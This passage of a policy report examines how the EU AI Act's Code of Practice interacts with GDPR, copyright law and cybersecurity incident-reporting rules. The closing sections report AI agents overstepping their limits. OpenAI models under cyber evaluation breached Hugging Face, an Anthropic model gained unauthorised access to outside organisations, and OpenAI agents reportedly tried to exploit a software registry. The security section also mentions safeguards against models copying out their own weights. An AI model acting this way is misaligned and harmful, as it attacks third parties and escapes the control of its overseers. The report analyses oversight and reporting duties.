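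Two other provisions save some work. In similar cases, an organisation may rely on an earlier fundamental rights assessment or on one carried out by the system's provider. The AI Office must produce a template questionnaire. If its headings matched those of a DPIA, an organisation could fill in both from one file.

The fundamental rights assessment does not become compulsory until December 2027, so the AI Office has time to align the forms before anyone has to do the work twice.

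### The joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR

The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, but the work has taken longer than planned. Andrews (2025), in *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*, reported that in late 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor expected the guidelines to be ready in early 2026.

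In March 2026 an EU official promised that draft guidance on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, with practical examples, would be released for consultation in the coming months. *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the institutions would not wait for negotiations on changes to the laws. By the middle of the year the draft had still not appeared, though *A view from Brussels* (2026), a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that it "could come soon". The column described a final version as possible by the end of 2026, which left about six months for publication, consultation and revision.

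The guidelines are to cover transparency and risk assessment, among other subjects. They could specify which parts of the Model Documentation Form an authority will accept in a DPIA, or how to combine the two impact assessments. They cannot change either law, and some of their advice on the GDPR may soon need revision if the data and cyber omnibus passes.

### What the data and cyber omnibus would change

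The Commission proposed this package in November 2025. Four of its changes to the GDPR matter most for AI developers:

- **Legitimate interest.** A new article would confirm that developers can rely on it to develop and operate AI, unless people's interests outweigh theirs or another law requires consent. People would have an unconditional right to object.
- **Sensitive data.** Developers could process leftover data on matters such as health or religion if they had tried to avoid collecting them. They would have to remove any they found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep them out of the model's outputs.
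- **The definition of personal data.** Information would not be personal for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient could do so.
- **Impact assessments.** There would be common EU lists of when a DPIA is necessary, and a common template.

Only the last of these is mainly about repeated work. The new article on legitimate interest would not remove any required document, because developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned.

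The change for sensitive data addresses a Court of Justice ruling that, if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item makes the processing unlawful unless an exception applies. Applied literally, this ruling would make most large-scale scraping unlawful. In its draft on scraping, the EDPB suggests that an earlier judgment on search engines, *GC and Others*, may cover sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally despite its precautions. The omnibus would replace this uncertain argument with a statutory exemption, which the conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* describe as covering "residual" sensitive data.

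Data protection authorities supported some changes in the package and opposed others. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators not to adopt the new definition of personal data, which they thought would weaken protection. They saw no need for a special article on legitimate interest, since Opinion 28/2024 already allows developers to rely on legitimate interest. They supported an exemption for leftover sensitive data but wanted clearer limits. A month earlier, in a statement on the AI Omnibus reproduced in IDPC's *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation* (2026), they had similarly warned that simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

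The Austrian privacy group noyb objected that the Commission would favour AI, a risky technology, over ordinary databases, which would remain under the full rules. Rights groups also doubt that a right to object would do much for people who don't know a developer has their data. The proposed right would still be stronger than the current one, because a company could not override it.

Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, replied that simplification "does not mean deregulation". He argued that the Commission had relied on the Court's case law and the EDPB's own opinions (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). This is a reasonable defence of the provisions on legitimate interest and sensitive data, which largely follow EDPB positions.

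The case for changing the definition of personal data is weaker. Under the EDPB's draft on anonymisation, too, the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, so the two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. But under Opinion 28/2024, a developer must consider what other people could extract from its model. If the law required the developer to disregard the means of later recipients, it might release a model as anonymous even though a skilled user could recover personal data from it. That user would then have duties under the GDPR, but might be impossible to find.

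The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament had not adopted its own by late November, so the final negotiations between the institutions had not begun. McGrath hoped for Parliament's position in the first quarter of 2027. Zenner, an adviser to Voss in Parliament, told the same conference that he expected Parliament's negotiations to continue beyond February.

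## Copyright: a chapter built on an existing directive

A developer that scrapes the web for training data copies other people's articles, books and pictures as well as their personal data. EU copyright law normally requires permission to copy a protected work, but developers rely on an exception that legislators adopted in 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The text and data mining exception

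The 2019 Copyright Directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy works for this purpose without asking or paying. They must have lawful access to the works and may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. The exception does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved this use "in an appropriate manner", such as by a machine-readable notice for online content. A separate article lets research organisations mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out of that.

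An author who does nothing therefore permits mining, whereas in most of copyright law silence means refusal.

Most websites that opt out do so through robots.txt. Google also recognises an entry in that file called Google-Extended, which lets a site opt out of AI training without leaving Google's search results. It is less clear whether a sentence in a site's terms of use is enough, because a crawler may not be able to interpret it.

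Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the Court of Justice, addressed this question on 3 November 2026. Advocates general advise the judges before a ruling, and the judges often follow the advice. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as opt-outs, and thinks terms of use can count if current crawlers reliably understand them. The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg had reasoned similarly in December 2025. It rejected an opt-out in ordinary English because nobody had shown that software could interpret it in 2021, when the copying took place.

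### Why the AI Act requires a copyright policy

Rightsholders struggle to enforce their opt-outs alone because they rarely know what a developer trained on. Copyright is also territorial. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, explains that training falls under the law of the place where it happens. If a developer copies French novels onto servers in California, American law determines whether it needed permission.

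The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data and to have a copyright policy. Under recital 106, every provider that places a model on the EU market should have such a policy, wherever the copying for training took place. According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), the aim is a level playing field, since a developer could otherwise gain an advantage by training in a country with laxer rules.

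*All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that this reach abroad appears only in the recital, not in Article 53. A developer could argue that its policy can ignore copying in California, because Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law and that law does not apply to copying there.

The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 53 applies to every provider on the EU market and expressly mentions opt-outs. Developers train most large models outside Europe, so a policy limited to European servers would achieve little. The EU also regularly sets conditions for products made abroad. But even if recital 106 is effective, it extends only the duty to have a copyright policy. A French novelist still could not sue under EU law over copies made in California, and would depend on the AI Office to act.

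This dispute matters less for signatories of the Code. Its crawling measures have no exception for crawlers outside the EU.

### The Copyright chapter's measures

The chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, has one commitment and five measures. The table compares them with the copyright directives.

| Measure | What signatories commit to do | Relation to copyright law |
|---|---|---|
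| 1.1 Policy | Describe their copyright policy in one document and make someone responsible for it | Goes further, since copyright law requires no policy |
| 1.2 Lawful access | Respect paywalls and other effective technical barriers | Restates existing law |
| | Keep crawlers off sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers | Makes "lawful access" concrete |
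| 1.3 Opt-outs | Follow robots.txt | Makes "machine-readable" concrete |
| | Follow other protocols that standards bodies have adopted, or that are technically workable, widely used and generally agreed | Makes "machine-readable" concrete |
| | Publish information about their crawlers and notify rightsholders automatically of changes | Goes further |
| 1.4 Outputs | Use proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content | Goes further, since copyright law leaves the method to the firm |
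| | Prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users about them | Goes further |
| 1.5 Complaints | Name a contact for rightsholders and deal with substantiated complaints within a reasonable time | Goes further |

A measure that goes further than copyright law may still stay within the AI Act. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with copyright law as a whole, and a policy that ignored a model's outputs would miss an obvious source of infringement. The complaints mechanism is harder to derive from Article 53. Its best justification is that a developer can learn from complaints which opt-outs its crawler has missed.

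Two other provisions are only recommendations. The chapter encourages signatories to publish a summary of their policy. It also encourages those with a search engine to make sure that opting out of AI training does not directly harm a site's place in the search index.

Measure 1.2 requires crawlers to avoid a narrower group of sites than the directive may require. Szpunar thinks developers are not allowed to scrape obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large online collections of pirated books). The Code excludes a site only after a court or public authority in the European Economic Area has recognised it as an infringer. A signatory that crawls a new shadow library could therefore comply with the Code but break copyright law.

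### Objections from developers and rightsholders

Developers can argue that they already had to obey copyright law, and that the chapter adds a complaints desk, a notification service and output safeguards that no legislator voted for. xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach when it declined to sign them. Developers also face a second enforcer, so a firm that wins a copyright case in court may still have to defend its policy to the AI Office and risk a fine. Nor does the chapter spare signatories the legal work in each country. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that they must still check their policy against the 27 national versions of EU copyright law.

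That last complaint is justified, but the extra work comes from the directive, which leaves each country to write its own copyright law. The objection about a second enforcer is weaker than it sounds. Copyright law does not require developers to file reports, so the policy document duplicates no existing paperwork. Developers can also use the same crawler logs as evidence for both the AI Office and a court.

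Rightsholders make nearly the opposite complaint. Under their exclusive rights, others needed prior consent to use their work, and MLex reports that critics argue legislators never designed the mining exception for copying on this scale. The directive lets rightsholders opt out in any appropriate manner, but the Code commits signatories to follow only robots.txt and protocols that pass a demanding test. One way to pass requires general agreement in discussions that include AI companies, so the companies have a say in which opt-outs they must follow. A songwriter also cannot use robots.txt to protect lyrics that fans have posted on their own sites.

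The drafters also dropped a measure that rightsholders wanted. The third draft would have committed signatories to make reasonable efforts to find out whether third-party datasets came from crawlers that followed robots.txt. The final chapter only confirms that copyright law still applies to such datasets.

The chapter cannot weaken anyone's legal rights, and it expressly preserves every appropriate way to opt out besides robots.txt. The rightsholders' practical worry is more convincing. If every large developer builds its crawler around robots.txt, an author who opts out in another valid way may have to go to court to enforce the opt-out.

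The value of an opt-out also depends on whether a publisher can afford to use it. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticises Szpunar for assuming that publishers can bargain with AI companies, though no competition authority has found that they can.

Some politicians want to go well beyond the Code. According to the slides *Copyright and wrong*, a report by Voss for the European Parliament calls for a rebuttable presumption that a model was trained on protected works if its provider fails to meet its transparency duties. The provider would then have to prove that it had not used the works, which would help authors who cannot see the training data. The report would also apply EU rules to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. This would settle the argument about recital 106, but it would require new legislation.

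### Who enforces copyright and who checks the policy

National courts decide whether a provider has infringed copyright, and can order it to stop and to pay damages. The Court of Justice interprets the directives for them. The AI Office decides whether the provider has an adequate copyright policy. Under Recital 108 of the AI Act, it should do so without assessing the training data work by work.

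Suppose a signatory's crawler, running on a server in Frankfurt, visits a regional newspaper's website. The site's robots.txt file admits all crawlers, but its terms of use prohibit text and data mining. The crawler follows robots.txt, finds no other protocol the Code requires it to follow, and copies 8,000 articles.

The AI Office would probably be satisfied, because the developer has a written policy, someone is responsible for it, and the crawler did what Measure 1.3 requires. The newspaper could still sue in Germany. If the court adopted Szpunar's view and found that current crawlers can reliably understand such terms, the opt-out would be valid and the mining exception would not apply. The developer would then have infringed copyright 8,000 times, even though it kept its commitments under the Code.

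Conversely, if the developer had trained only on texts it had licensed but had never written a policy, the newspaper would have no claim. The AI Office could still fine the developer for breaching Article 53.

This division leaves rightsholders with few ways to use the AI Act themselves. Unlike downstream firms, they have no formal right to complain to the AI Office about a model provider. They can complain to the signatory under Measure 1.5, but only about breaches of the Code, and the chapter sets no fixed deadline for a reply. However, the AI Office has already questioned companies about copyright without waiting for formal complaints.

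### GEMA v OpenAI and GEMA v Suno: songs inside a model

Two Munich judgments concern works that a model has memorised, meaning that users can get it to repeat them. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the outputs and that the mining exception covered its training.

The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers and concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court accepted that the text and data mining exception covers building a training dataset, but held that it does not cover memorisation in the finished model.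 Memorisation goes beyond mining a text for information because the model then contains the text itself.

Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The judgment is not final, and the case is pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

The same regional court applied this reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the case concerned six works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and that Suno's use of them for training was undisputed. The court held that unlicensed training infringes copyright if relatively simple prompts make the model reproduce the works.

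Other lawyers and judges disagree that a model can be a copy. A week before the OpenAI judgment, the English High Court found that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy under British law, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. The Google-funded paper *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026) argues that training is not reproduction as such, because a model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix the protected expression.

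That reasonably describes how a model handles most of its training data, but it is less persuasive for a song that the model can repeat at length. If a user can retrieve the lyrics with a simple prompt, it should matter little that the model stores them as numbers, since every digital file does the same. The Munich reasoning is also narrower than the headlines suggest, because it does not prohibit training on works that the model cannot reproduce, and famous songs are unusually easy to memorise because they appear on so many websites.

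If higher courts uphold the judgments, Measure 1.4 will protect signatories less than they may have hoped. A filter that blocks song lyrics in a chatbot's answers is a technical safeguard of the kind the Code requires, but it does not remove any copy stored in the model's parameters. The developer would have to either prevent memorisation, for example by removing repeated texts from the training data, or buy a licence. Developers could look for memorised songs with the same kind of extraction tests that data protection authorities expect for personal data, so one testing programme could cover both copyright and data protection law.

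The judgments also offer rightsholders a way around the problem of training abroad. If a model contains a copy of a song, storing the model on a German server makes a copy in Germany, even if the developer trained it in California. Rightsholders could then rely on copyright law itself instead of recital 106.

### Like Company v Google: news articles in chatbot answers

In the first generative AI case at the Court of Justice, Like Company, which runs a Hungarian website about Lake Balaton, says that Google's chatbot Gemini used its articles without permission. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court in April 2025, and the judges heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. They are still deliberating and have not set a date for the judgment.

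Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, a related right in the 2019 directive that covers the online use of news articles by internet services, rather than on copyright in the articles. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's main example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini's response included an invented pool with exact dimensions.

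In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He nevertheless concluded that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works, subject to lawful access and opt-outs. He cautions that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional.

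His main advice concerns chatbots that search the web and use what they find in their answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Facts remain free for anyone to repeat. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks a chatbot can infringe the publisher's reproduction right in two situations:

- it gets around a paywall or another effective technical barrier to reach the article;
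- its answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, so that the reader no longer needs the original.

The chatbot's provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it. The dolphin summary probably does not infringe, because most of its details were not in the article.

The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* had warned that a rash decision by the Court could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by multinationals, without ensuring that creators give consent or receive a fair share. Szpunar's approach largely avoids that risk for training, because developers would not need a licence for works whose owners have not opted out.

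If the judges follow him, the basic design of the Copyright chapter will be sound. Its measures on paywalls and robots.txt match his conditions for lawful training, though signatories would also have to avoid obviously illegal sites even if no authority has listed them, and watch for opt-outs in terms of use. He also recommends that rightsholders use the AI Act's training-data summary to check whether developers respect their opt-outs. But the summary names only the most heavily scraped sites, so it will rarely help a small publisher.

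The chapter does not cover retrieval. Measures 1.2 and 1.3 apply to crawlers that collect material for mining and training, and the technical safeguards in Measure 1.4 concern outputs that reproduce training content. A signatory could follow all three measures and still run a chatbot that fetches today's news and repeats it almost word for word. Cornelißen notes that a common robots.txt signal that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect covers only training, so it leaves the same gap.

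The next review of the Code could extend Measure 1.4 to retrieved articles. Developers would object that Article 53 regulates the model, while retrieval is a function of the chatbot. But Measure 1.4 already addresses what systems built on the model produce, and Article 53 requires a policy on related rights as well as copyright. The extension would add little work for signatories that run their own chatbots, because they would have to take measures against copying from retrieved articles anyway to avoid liability to publishers, provided the AI Office accepted those measures as evidence of compliance.

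## Cybersecurity and incident reporting: one event, several reports

Intruders can steal a model even if its developer trained it lawfully and tested it well. If they copy its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, they can run it on their own computers without the developer's filters or monitoring. The AI Act therefore requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect their models and report serious incidents. Cybersecurity, data protection and financial law have their own reporting rules, so one break-in can lead to reports under four laws within five days.

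### How signatories protect model weights

Commitment 6 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter expands Article 55's single sentence on cybersecurity into a list of safeguards. They must be strong enough to meet the signatory's security goal, which covers its own employees as well as outside attackers. As Samwald and colleagues set them out, these include:

- a register of every device and location that holds the weights;
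- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit;
- strict limits on the people and software with access to them;
- background checks on staff, and barriers that stop a model from copying itself out;
- independent security reviews.

The duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can download, because stealing it would give the thief nothing new.

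Signatories may replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective, but they must justify the replacement in the Model Report. They also explain there how far their security follows international standards or similar guidance, and include any available reports from outside security reviewers.

Much of this work overlaps with NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors. AI development is not one of these sectors, but NIS2 covers cloud computing providers and online search engines, and a company that sells hosted access to a model is probably a cloud computing provider. NIS2 requires access controls, encryption policies, staff security and plans for handling incidents.

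A developer can use the same login system and staff checks for both laws. NIS2 has no special rules for model weights, so a NIS2 audit might not check whether the developer knows where every copy is. If the developer asks its auditors to check this too, one audit could provide most of the evidence for both authorities.

### When signatories must report an incident

The Code turns Article 55's "without undue delay" into deadlines that depend on the harm:

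- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- **10 days** for a death;
- **15 days** for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

The deadline runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it.

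The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If a signatory lacks some of this information, it notes what is missing. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds the root cause and any related patterns the company found while monitoring the model.

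According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The Commission has published a form for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that submitting one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The Code covers the theft of model weights more clearly than the Act does. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads to death or serious harm to health, disrupts critical infrastructure, breaches fundamental rights law, or seriously damages property or the environment. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that stolen weights are not a serious incident until someone uses them to cause such harm. This reading of the Act is plausible, but it would defeat much of the purpose of reporting,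 because the AI Office would learn of the theft too late to prepare. The Code's five-day deadline resolves the question only for signatories.

### Deadlines under the other laws

Three laws besides NIS2 require incident reports: the GDPR, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for financial firms, and the Cyber Resilience Act for hardware and software products. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026.

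| Law | Who reports, and what | First report | Later reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Signatory whose model was involved in a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | At least every 4 weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| NIS2 | Organisation in a listed sector with a significant incident | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report one month after that | National cybersecurity response team or authority |
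| Cyber Resilience Act: exploited flaw | Manufacturer whose product has a flaw that attackers are using | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Cyber Resilience Act: severe incident | Manufacturer with an incident that affects its product's security | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report one month after that | National response team and ENISA |
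| GDPR | Controller with a breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Missing details in stages | Data protection authority |
| DORA | Financial firm with a major IT incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it | 72 hours after the first report, then a final report one month after that | Financial supervisor |

The deadlines also start at different times. Under NIS2 and the GDPR, they start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident or breach, whoever caused it. Under DORA, a bank must first decide whether the incident is major. A developer might therefore have to report a break-in to a cybersecurity authority well before it knows whether its model played any part.

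The Cyber Resilience Act applies to a chatbot app that people install, but generally not to a service they use only through a website. The Act already avoids some repetition, because manufacturers report through one platform that sends the information to the national response team and ENISA at the same time.

### A theft of weights and customer data, hour by hour

Suppose a signatory sells hosted access to its most capable model and also runs a chatbot. One of its customers is a bank in the same country, which uses the model to answer its own customers' questions about payments. At 9:00 on a Monday, the signatory's security team establishes that intruders have copied the model's weights, the chatbot users' account details and the bank customers' conversations.

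The developer must report under NIS2, because the rules for cloud providers treat the theft of trade secrets as a significant incident. The bank must report under DORA if the model supports one of its critical services, because malicious access that may cause data losses then counts as a major incident. DORA's separate rules for technology suppliers do not require the developer to submit this report.

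The table gives the latest time for each step, assuming that the developer informs the bank after two hours and the bank needs another ten to classify the incident.

| Hour | Step | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer discovers the theft | |
| 2 | Developer informs the bank | Bank |
| 12 | Bank classifies the incident as major | |
| 16 | Bank's initial report under DORA | Financial supervisor |
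| 24 | Developer's early warning under NIS2 | National response team |
| 72 | Developer's full notification under NIS2 | National response team |
| 72 | Developer's GDPR notification about its chatbot users | Data protection authority |
| 74 | Bank's GDPR notification about its customers | Data protection authority |
| 88 | Bank's intermediate report under DORA | Financial supervisor |
| 120 | Developer's initial report under the Code | AI Office |

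The final reports under NIS2 and DORA are due about a month later. If the developer resolves the incident on day 30, its final report under the Code is due by day 90.

That makes ten reports to four authorities, six from the developer and four from the bank. The total leaves out the developer's message to the bank and any letters to customers, which the GDPR requires if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

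Small changes in the facts change the number of reports. If the intruders also tampered with the developer's installable app, the Cyber Resilience Act could add three more. If they took only the weights, the bank might have nothing to report, but the developer might still have to notify the data protection authority, because the weights can contain personal data.

It is also unclear when the theft of a model counts as resolved. The developer can close the security hole but cannot get the copy back. If the AI Office considered the incident unresolved for as long as the thieves had the weights, the developer would have to send an update every four weeks indefinitely. The Office could avoid this by issuing guidance that an incident is resolved once the developer has stopped the breach and taken reasonable steps against misuse of the stolen copy.

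### Which of the ten reports are duplicates

Several of the ten reports contain the same information, but none is a complete duplicate. The table compares what each law requires across the full series of reports.

| Information | NIS2 | GDPR | DORA | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm or likely consequences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company's response | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
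| Root cause | Yes | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
| Technical traces of the intruders | Yes, if available | No | Yes, if relevant | Not expressly |
| Number of people and records affected | Not expressly | Yes, approximately | Number of clients | Victim or affected group |
| The model and its role | No | No | No | Yes |

Three kinds of information are common to all four laws. The developer must describe the break-in to the response team, the data protection authority and the AI Office, and the bank must describe it to its supervisor and the data protection authority. Together they must describe the same event five times, not counting updates.

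The authorities need these facts for different reasons. The response team can help the developer contain the attack and warn other companies. The data protection authority checks whether people know that strangers may have read their conversations, and the financial supervisor needs to know whether the bank can still serve its customers. The AI Office has to judge what somebody could do with the stolen model. If the developer reported only to the response team, the AI Office might never learn how dangerous the model was.

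The two GDPR notifications come closest to duplication, because the same authority receives both. They concern different people, but the cause and most of the response are identical. According to EDPB guidance, the bank can authorise the developer to notify the authority on its behalf, although the bank remains responsible. Including this authorisation in their contract would save the bank work when it is busy with its DORA reports.

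The early warning and full notification under NIS2 do not duplicate each other either. The warning is a short message that gives the response team time to act, and mainly covers whether the attack seems malicious and whether it might affect other countries. The full notification follows two days later and adds the developer's assessment of the attack's severity.

#### A rule against double reporting for high-risk systems

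The AI Act already limits double reporting in one area. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. For many high-risk uses, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law need only report breaches of fundamental rights law under Article 73. Most companies will not need this exception before December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that also makes companies accountable. The Commission says the guidance also explains how the Article 73 duty relates to other legal obligations.

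Article 55 gives model providers no exception like the one in Article 73. Copying that exception unchanged would be a mistake, because a NIS2 report goes to a different authority and does not have to mention the model.

It would be better for the AI Office to accept a copy of the NIS2 notification with a supplement on the model. The developer in the example could send both at hour 72, leaving blank whatever it did not yet know about the model. It would not have to describe the break-in again, and the AI Office would learn of the theft two days earlier than the Code requires. The earlier notice matters because the AI Office is the last of the four authorities to receive a report, although it is the one responsible for the risks of the stolen model.

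The AI Office could make this change through guidance or its reporting form. It might save only a few hours in total, but the security staff who know the facts are also trying to stop the attack.

### The proposed single entry point

The data and cyber omnibus would go further and create a single entry point for incident reports, run by ENISA. Companies would submit reports there, and the system would pass them to the right authorities. The proposal covers NIS2, the GDPR and DORA, as well as EU rules on electronic identification and on the resilience of critical organisations. ENISA could build the entry point on the platform it already runs for the Cyber Resilience Act.

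Each law would keep its own definition of a reportable incident, and each authority would keep its powers. The bank in the example would still report under DORA even if the developer had already reported the same theft under NIS2.

The proposal does not cover reports under the AI Act, so the entry point would handle eight of the ten reports in the example, and the developer would still send its two reports under the Code separately. The omission is surprising because the package is meant to reduce repeated reporting, and the Commission proposed it together with the AI Omnibus. The AI Office could still use compatible fields in its own form so that developers could transfer the shared information automatically.

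The Commission also wants to change the GDPR so that organisations report only breaches likely to put people at high risk, and have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The higher threshold would eliminate some reports. The longer deadline would help less in the example, because the developer would still have to describe the same theft under NIS2 within 72 hours.

An entry point could save considerable work if it lets a company enter the facts once and add only what each authority needs. A website that just puts the existing forms in one place would save little more than a few logins. Collecting reports centrally also creates a security risk, because a database of recent breaches would be valuable to attackers.

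#### The Council's position

The Council, which represents the member states, no longer supports a single entry point at EU level. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that under the position agreed in October 2026, each member state would have its own entry point. The position also includes an EU-level information point and rules to make notifications more uniform and easier across borders.

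A national entry point could work as well as ENISA's for a developer and a bank in the same country. If they were in different countries, they would use two entry points, and the authorities would have to recognise that both had reported the same theft. The Council's plan relies on common forms and good connections between national systems, which have to work at least as well as one central system would.

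The Council's version would also make it harder to add the AI Act later. Sending reports to an EU body such as the AI Office through 27 national systems makes little sense, and ENISA's entry point would have been a more natural route. A link from the national systems to the AI Office could still work, but legislators or the Office would have to arrange it.

Until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text, companies will continue to use separate channels.

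### What happened after the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a security breach without publicly identifying who was responsible. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had caused the breach, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI had been evaluating the cyber capabilities of unreleased models.

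The two companies had different deadlines. Any reporting duty Hugging Face had under NIS2 or the GDPR began when it discovered the breach, even if it did not know an AI agent was behind it. Whether it had to report would depend on the services it offers in the EU, the severity of the breach and the data involved. OpenAI's five-day deadline under the Code began when it learned that its models were involved. If it learned this only on the day of its announcement, it had until 26 July to report.

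Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office. At the time of the incident, the Office could not yet enforce the duty to report.

The AI Office later made formal requests for more information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, the Office judged the documents the two companies had provided voluntarily to be insufficient. The requests also concerned an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

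This case involves almost no duplicated reporting. NIS2, the GDPR and DORA generally require reports from the organisation whose services or data an incident affects. Hugging Face could describe what happened on its servers, but only OpenAI could explain which models it had been testing and why its safeguards had failed. Of the four laws, only the AI Act was clearly designed to get this information from the developer.

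#### Whether the AI Act covers models in testing

If the AI Act does not apply to models that are still in testing, cybersecurity law will not fill the gap. The victims might have to report a break-in, but the developer of the model behind it might have no duty to tell anyone in the EU.

Lawyers still disagree about this, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

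The Code is clearer than the Act about incidents before a model's release. Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the chapter expressly says this includes development before release. A signatory therefore has little justification for not reporting a serious incident during testing. Developers that have not signed can still argue that the Act excludes models in testing.

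#### Incidents that nobody has to report

A second case involving OpenAI shows how much incident reporting depends on the meaning of "serious". In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, that May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and for retrieving public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

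A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, although the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

If OpenAI's account is right, there was probably no serious incident to report. Even if the researchers are right, a failed attack may count only as a near miss. The Code treats near misses as a possible reason to update the Model Report, and signatories must mention related near misses when they report a serious incident. But the Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own, so the AI Office may hear about a failed attack months later, or from outsiders, as it seems to have done here.

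NIS2 also does not require companies to report near misses, but it allows them to do so voluntarily. The AI Office could offer developers a similar channel, with a much shorter form than the one for serious incidents. Requiring a full report on every failed attempt would be excessive, because developers deliberately test whether their models can attack computer systems. A sensible threshold would be whether the model reached a system outside the test without permission. This would cover an attempted attack on a public software registry, but not the thousands of simulated attacks that stay inside a laboratory.

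## Banking, medical devices and machinery: general-purpose models in regulated sectors

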